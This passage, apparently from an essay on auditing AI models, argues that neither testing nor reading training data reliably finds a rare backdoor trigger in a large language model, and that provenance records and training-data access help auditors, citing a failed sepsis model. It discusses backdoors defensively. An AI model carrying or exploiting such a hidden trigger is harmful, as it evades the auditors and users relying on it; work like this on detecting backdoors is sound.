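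If the fault is a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one patient in 100,000, the same test has only a 1% chance of including the trigger. Reading all 10,000 training records would take about four weeks and might well reveal it. Reading the 155 million documents behind a 13-billion-parameter language model would take more than a thousand years of full-time work. Neither testing nor reading is reliable on its own against an unknown trigger in a model like that, and the auditor's best hope is a provenance record that narrows the search to a suspicious source.

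Access to training data also helps after a test finds a problem with a model. The Michigan researchers could show that the sepsis model failed, but someone with the training records and code could have corrected the suspected fault, retrained the model and checked whether it still missed the same cases.
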